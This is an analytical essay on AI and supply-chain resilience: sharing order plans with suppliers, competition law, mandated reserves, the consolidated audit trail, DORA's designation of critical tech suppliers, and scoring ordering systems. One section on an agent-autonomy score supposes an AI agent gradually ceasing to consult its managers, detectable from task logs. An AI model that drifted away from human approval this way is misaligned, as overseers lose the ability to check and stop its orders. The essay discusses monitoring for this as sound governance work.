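### Sharing sales and plans with suppliers

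A supplier can cope with uneven orders if it knows about them early. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (2026) cites earlier research which found that when a buyer shares its planned orders, the supplier's costs depend on how far the buyer revises the plan, and not necessarily on how much the orders vary. For example, a dairy can handle a regular Monday rush more easily than a store chain raising its planned order from 500 cartons to 900 on the morning of delivery.

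In supplier-managed stock, the retailer lets the supplier decide when to deliver and how much. *The effect of VMI dynamics on the bullwhip effect* explains that this removes one round of ordering decisions and some of the delay before the supplier learns what shoppers bought. Disney and Towill (2003) concluded in *Vendor‐managed inventory and bullwhip reduction in a two‐level supply chain* that the arrangement can completely eliminate two causes of amplification, order batching and the inflated orders that rationing provokes. It also copes much better with surges caused by promotions. The benefit was less clear for amplification caused by forecasting, since the supplier still has to forecast.

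Shared sales data reduced the amplification in the four-stage milk chain too, but did not remove it. Supplier-managed stock also makes the retailer depend on the supplier's software, and that dependence left the shop in Dhar's simulation without goods.

Competition law rarely prevents a supermarket from telling a dairy what it has sold. It is much stricter about rivals telling each other what they plan to charge or order, because they could use the information to restrict supply and raise prices. In the EU, exchanging such plans can be illegal even without proof that it harmed customers. Rivals can also break the law by exchanging plans through a go-between, so a dairy or software vendor that passes one chain's plans to another can put all three at legal risk.

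Sharing totals is safer than sharing individual figures. A neutral body could collect ten chains' order plans for a holiday and give the dairy only the sum. This fails with only two chains, because each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's. Measuring how closely the chains' forecast errors match is easier to reconcile with the law, because it uses past errors rather than future plans.

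Governments can also make exceptions to competition rules, as Britain did in March 2020 so that supermarkets could share data on stock levels and cooperate on deliveries during the pandemic. Allowing a limited exchange of data before a crisis would be more useful, because an exception granted during one comes too late to show whether the supermarkets' programs were likely to make mistakes at the same time.

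Sharing more information can also encourage over-ordering. If the dairy announced that the chains' plans added up to twice its capacity, each chain would have a reason to order more before the milk ran out. The announcement is safer if the dairy has already said how it will divide the milk if there isn't enough.

### Reserves that the law requires

Someone has to hold stock or spare capacity to supply more milk, because sharing data doesn't produce any. Some governments don't leave it to firms to decide whether to hold that stock or capacity.

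| Reserve | Typical requirement | Who bears the cost | How it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Under the international Basel III standards, shareholders' funds equal to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, on top of the minimum | Shareholders, and partly borrowers | A bank may draw on it but must then limit dividends and bonuses |
| Oil | Importing members of the International Energy Agency hold 90 days of net imports | Taxpayers or fuel buyers, depending on the country | Governments release it, often jointly |
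| Medicines in Finland | Three to ten months of normal use for listed medicines | Companies and health services, with some state compensation | Holders need official permission to go below the requirement |
| Medicines in France | Two months for medicines of major therapeutic interest, and more for some | Manufacturers | Manufacturers supply from it during a shortage |

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, who absorb losses before lenders do. Requiring more of it limits borrowing, and less borrowing would have weakened the spiral of forced sales in August 2007. The largest banks must hold extra capital because their failure would hurt many others. No comparable requirement applies to a small Hungarian firm whose shutdown would affect a quarter of the network's output.

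A required reserve helps only if its owner can use it. If a store must have 33 tins on the shelf at all times, it can't sell them in a bad week, when people need them. A regulator has to say in advance when firms may go below the requirement. The Bank of England allowed this in March 2020, when it cut one bank buffer from 1 percent to zero so that banks could keep lending.

Cost is the other difficulty. In 2024 French regulators fined 11 drug companies about 8 million euros for holding too little stock. A company that earns little on an old antibiotic may stop selling it if it also has to pay for months of storage, which would make shortages worse. Compensation like Finland's reduces that risk but moves the cost to taxpayers. Filling a national stockpile can also leave neighboring countries short. Fresh milk can't be stored for months, so a reserve would have to be spare processing capacity,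 cold storage with backup power, or milk powder.

### Which safeguards a firm will pay for

A firm has reason to adopt a safeguard if it costs less than the losses the firm itself expects without it. Some safeguards cost more than that but less than the expected losses to everyone, so society would benefit from them but the firm has little financial reason to adopt them.

A hard block on a firm's own orders usually passes both, because a firm that sends a mistaken order normally bears most of the loss. But competition can push firms to go without one. Before 2010, some brokers let customers trade on exchanges with no checks on their orders. Customers who traded very fast valued the time this saved, so a broker that checked orders could lose business to one that didn't. The market access rule removed that disadvantage by applying to every broker.

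Smoothing and data sharing mostly benefit the supplier, while the store pays for the extra stock or gives up information. A contract can fix this mismatch because only two firms have to agree. If seven more cartons of safety stock cost a store $2 a day and steadier orders save the dairy $5, a daily discount of $3 leaves both better off. Large chains may get such terms more easily than small shops, whose orders matter less to the dairy.

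Contracts work poorly when the benefit goes to firms and people outside them. A cannery that holds a month of spare stock protects its customers' customers, who don't know the cannery exists. A retail chain that keeps 33 tins of safety stock while its rivals keep 16 has higher costs every week, and in a crisis its rivals' shoppers empty its shelves. Efforts to make AI investors' decisions less correlated have the same problem, since an investor who gives up a popular model bears any loss of accuracy alone.

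Joint action is also necessary where a safeguard works only if everyone follows compatible rules, as when US exchanges reopen after a halt. Data centers are a current example, because a site that stays connected through a brief disturbance takes a small risk with its own servers, while most of the benefit goes to the grid. That is a reason to require sites to stay connected. The food system has no equivalent of the grid operator, which sees the total load and knows within seconds when too many customers have disconnected.

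## Finding and rating the systems that many others depend on

A shopper looking at an empty shelf can't tell whether a late truck, a poor harvest or a bad forecast caused it, and the store manager may not know either. A regulator would have to identify the most important ordering systems before it could set hard limits on their orders or obtain shared data from them.

### Why software failures in logistics leave few traces

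Contracts between grocers and software vendors are usually confidential, and so are the models. A grocer may not know whose model and computers its vendor rents. EU food law requires each firm to record its food suppliers and the firms it sells to, so inspectors can trace a contaminated batch, but no one has to record which program ordered the batch.

Public records of AI failures are likely to understate how often ordering software fails. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue run by a nonprofit, and the OECD's incident monitor both rely mainly on news reports. A chatbot that insults a customer soon makes the news because the customer has a screenshot. If a forecasting error leaves four supermarket chains short of milk, newspapers will probably report the shortage without mentioning the software.

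Legal duties to report AI incidents mostly don't cover this software either. The EU's AI Act requires reports for the most capable general-purpose models and, from December 2027, for high-risk systems. California and New York require reports from developers of frontier models. In November 2026, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk, but it has no similar reason to question the maker of an ordinary ordering program. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes new reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers many more products. Those duties concern security, so they don't cover wrong forecasts.

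There is better information about computer failures in finance than in food. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures covered in the first annual report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). Nobody seems to collect enough reports from supermarkets to calculate the same share for food.

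### What it cost to trace every US share order

US regulators took almost five months to publish their account of the Flash Crash, which lasted half an hour. In July 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to plan a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders from all US markets for shares and options. According to the exchange group MIAX (2026), the trail must track every order from its creation through any routing, change or cancellation, and include information about the customer.

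The SEC approved the plan in November 2016, and brokers began sending data in 2020, a decade after the crash. Building the system cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. The 2016 estimate for running it was about $55 million a year, but by November 2024 the projection exceeded $248 million (ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Orders Operating Cost Cuts to CAT* (2025)). The system's operator, CAT LLC (2025), set aside $160 million of its revised 2025 budget of $228 million for cloud computing.

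Critics also objected to the collection of so much private data, and in 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the order that determined who would pay for it. In March 2026 the SEC (2026) imposed a spending cap and allowed the operator to delete data more than three years old. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) puts this year's expenses at $147 million, still more than two and a half times the original estimate.

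The Flash Crash, which inspired this audit trail, began in E-mini futures, but the audit trail covers only shares and options. It also can't show why a program placed an order.

An audit trail for food would be even harder to build, but regulators need a record of every order only to reconstruct how a disturbance grew from firm to firm. To find a possible common cause, they need a much smaller record of which firms depend on which suppliers.

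### How regulators rate banks and their suppliers

Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board has published a list of banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. It uses a score designed by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. The score has thirteen indicators in five categories, and each category counts for a fifth of the total:

- size
- interconnectedness, such as lending to and borrowing from other financial firms
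- substitutability, such as the volume of payments that other banks would have to take over
- complexity, such as holdings of derivatives and assets that are hard to value
- cross-border activity

For each indicator, the committee compares a bank with all the large banks in its sample:

indicator score = bank's amount ÷ total for the whole sample × 10,000

Suppose a bank has 4 percent of the sample's total for size, 3 percent for interconnectedness, 5 percent for substitutability, 3 percent for complexity and 2 percent for cross-border activity. Its average is 3.4 percent, or 340 points. A bank normally joins the list at 130 points, and one with 340 must hold extra capital equal to 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) named 29 banks. Eight are American, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup.

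The Basel score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely the failure is. It leaves out correlation between banks, so two banks with identical investments get the same scores as two similar-sized banks with nothing in common, although the first pair is more likely to fail together.

DORA applies a similar idea to the technology companies that serve financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets out the test, which works as follows:

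1. Each financial firm keeps a register of its contracts for technology services, and supervisors collect the registers.
2. Supervisors check whether the firms that use a supplier for critical or important work make up at least 10 percent of some category, such as banks, both by number and by assets.
3. They check whether its customers include institutions that the system depends on, for example a global bank and a major clearing house.
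4. They check whether at least 10 percent of the firms in some category have no adequate alternative or would find it very difficult to switch.
5. If the supplier meets all these thresholds, they judge how badly an interruption would hurt its customers, whether those customers depend on one another, and whether critical services rely on the same subcontractors.

The question about subcontractors is meant to reveal hidden common sources, such as a tin factory that supplies two apparently independent canneries. Suppliers that meet the criteria for designation can argue their case before supervisors make the final decision, and the rest have no new duties.

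On 18 November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and SAP among them. SAP also sells supply-chain software. EU supervisors can therefore look up which banks depend on SAP, but they have no register showing which grocers do.

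Supervisors can inspect a designated supplier, demand information from it and recommend changes. In some cases they can also impose penalties. It is less clear whether these powers give them much control. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about control over the cloud providers, because the list names some companies' EU subsidiaries.

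No specialist AI developer is on the list yet. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that such companies would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable (Business Quarter, *European regulators consider direct AI supervision*, 2026).

Britain has a similar system. Its finance ministry may designate a supplier if a disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and must consider how many firms use the supplier and for what. The process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The ministry designated four cloud providers in July 2026 and five more companies in November, including Bloomberg and BlackRock (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock rents out Aladdin,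 a platform that other investors use to analyze risks and manage portfolios, so its designation is the closest existing precedent for designating a vendor of shared planning software.

The Critical Entities Resilience Directive is the only one of these laws that covers food. Governments had to assess the risks to essential services by January 2026 and identify critical companies by 17 July. They have to consider the number of users and dependent sectors, the likely severity and duration of a disruption, market share, the area affected and the available alternatives. A designated company has nine months to assess its risks and must normally report a serious disruption within 24 hours. Governments tell the Commission how many companies they have designated in each sector, but they don't have to publish the names.

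These criteria would suit planning software well, but the directive applies them to food producers, wholesalers and logistics firms. A software vendor is not a food business, though it might qualify as a cloud provider. The directive also covers cloud providers but leaves their resilience duties to other laws.

### Three systems rated by contact and by dependence

A comparison shows how much the choice of criteria matters. Suppose a region's shoppers buy 80 percent of their food from forty chains, each with 2 percent of the market, and the rest from small independent shops. The table compares one shop's chatbot for questions about opening hours and recipes, an ordering model that one chain built for itself, and a planning service that places orders for all forty chains. The scores are illustrative rather than measured, and run from 0 to 3, with 3 the most worrying.

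| Criterion | Shop's chatbot | One grocer's ordering model | Planning service for forty grocers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with consumers | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependents | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Lack of substitutes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation of failures | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Speed of harm | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of reversal | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total without contact | 5 | 7 | 13 |

The chatbot scores highest on contact with consumers, and the other two systems tie for last. The planning service has by far the highest total on the other five criteria. The chatbot would overtake it overall only if contact with consumers were weighted more than two and two-thirds times as heavily as each of the other criteria.

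Much of the difference comes from whether customers can shop elsewhere. If one chain's ordering model fails and its shelves are empty, the other shops need to sell only about 2 percent more than usual to serve its customers. If the planning service fails and all forty chains run out of stock, the independent shops would have to sell five times as much as usual, even though the planning service and the single chain's model could be the same program.

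Adding the scores together also has a weakness. The chatbot gets two points for correlation, because thousands of other shops' chatbots may run on the same language model, and three for speed, because a wrong answer reaches the shopper at once. Its total is only two points below the ordering model's, although a chatbot failure would barely matter. DORA avoids this by making suppliers pass every threshold. If a system had to score at least two on dependents, substitutes and correlation, only the planning service would qualify.

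A list of suppliers would still miss some important systems, such as ordering software that a chain with 30 percent of the market might write solely for its own use. A score for large companies, like the one for banks, would be more likely to identify such software. But size can't be the only test, because some of the most critical firms in the Hungarian supply network were small.

The rating would also have to change over time, because a planning service with two customers in January could have forty by December without any change to its code. The Financial Stability Board updates its list of banks every year, whereas a provider classifies a system under the AI Act before selling it.

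### A score for the autonomy of supply-chain agents

Researchers have also proposed rating AI agents by how independently they work. In July 2026, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, published a score that a company can calculate from a log of an agent's tasks:

autonomy = w₁ × (tasks the agent set itself ÷ all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks on which it consulted someone ÷ all tasks)

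A company can choose the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. Suppose an agent completes 20 tasks, sets 15 of them itself and asks for advice or approval on four. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.78. The log grows as the agent works, so a company could notice if the agent gradually stopped consulting its managers.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 simulated Beer Games of ten weeks each, with a language model in every role. They gave one company's agent one of five instructions, which ranged from leaving all decisions to the user to working with no user input, and kept the other three agents at the middle setting. Higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and the wholesaler could have been due to chance.

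I would not base a policy on that difference. The retailers met only 29 percent of demand on average, and none of them did well. Orders took at least four weeks to arrive, so anything an agent ordered in the last four weeks of the game came too late to help. Most of the autonomy scores were high, with an average of 0.83, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents under close supervision.

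The experiment also reveals a problem with the score. An agent that asked for approval on every task got a lower autonomy score than one that never asked, even though the simulated user approved every request so that consultation would not affect the results. In a real company, a manager who clicks "approve" without reading, much as the Citigroup trader could click past alerts, would lower the score in the same way.

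Trumpler and colleagues present the score as a tool for governance and warn against treating it as a measure of an agent's intelligence or performance. It doesn't measure systemic risk either. A plain order-up-to formula that never sets its own tasks and never consults anyone scores 0.5 with equal weights, whether it serves one grocer or forty. The counters that disconnected Virginia's data centers from the grid together had no goals or plans. Autonomy is more useful for judging speed and reversibility, because it indicates whether a person has a chance to stop an order before it leaves the firm.

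### Can regulators measure correlation before a crisis?

Correlation is the hardest of the five criteria to rate in advance. If two chains' weekly forecast errors over one year have a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error is about 0.25 either way, so the true correlation could be close to zero or above 0.5. More data would narrow the range, but even ten quiet years of it wouldn't show how the programs respond to a port closure. Hedge funds likewise had years of records that did not prepare them for August 2007.

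Regulators can instead look for the causes of correlation by recording, before anything goes wrong, whether two chains use the same vendor, model, weather forecast or cloud region. The Bank of England and the FCA did some of this for finance in a 2026 survey, which found AI from outside suppliers in 53 percent of the systems most important to firms. A shared supplier doesn't prove that firms will make the same mistakes, but it can help regulators decide which firms to examine.

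Regulators could then test the systems with a common scenario, as they already do with banks. They could send ten chains the same invented typhoon warning and ask each to report what its program would order. If total orders came to twice what suppliers could deliver, regulators would have identified a potential shortage that no chain could detect alone. Only regulators would see each chain's answer, so the chains would not have to share plans with their rivals. The test would still miss events that nobody thought to include.

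### Who should do the rating, and at what cost

A broad rule could burden many harmless tools. The methods used in finance largely avoid this because they select only a few of thousands of suppliers. The EU has designated 19 suppliers and Britain nine, and the British government intends to designate "only a small number", according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*. A route planner used by a haulier with six trucks would fall far below the thresholds.

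The registers are the larger burden, because every financial firm has to keep one even if none of its suppliers is critical. For food, it would take less work to ask the vendors. A planning company with forty grocers as customers could list what each uses the software for, so the grocers wouldn't all have to fill in the same form. Someone also has to pay the inspectors, and British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

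Designation might also make concentration worse, because grocers could take it as an official endorsement and move to the designated vendor. Business Quarter reports that AI companies have expressed interest in joining the DORA framework, so some may see a commercial advantage in it.

Another objection is that AI law is the wrong place for these ratings. The strongest evidence for this is that the existing methods that work come from financial law. They apply to any important technology, which is sensible because AI caused neither the Blue Yonder outage nor the AWS outage. Sector regulators also know what a disruption would do. A grid regulator can calculate how much demand a fault could remove, while an AI office would have to ask someone else for that figure. Overlapping rules can also cause problems. Clancy (2024), in *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks*, reported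 a policy-maker's warning that the Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's rules on banks' models.

Sectors differ greatly in how well their regulators could find and rate these systems. Food regulators mostly employ hygiene inspectors, few of whom could examine a forecasting model. A sector regulator also sees only part of a supplier that serves several sectors. AWS is on both the EU and British lists because financial firms depend on it. Financial supervisors will ask how an outage would affect banks, but they have no duty to ask whether it would also stop many grocers from ordering milk. Sector regulators are probably the right people to rate and inspect these systems, but they would need a shared register of suppliers to notice when several sectors depend on the same one.
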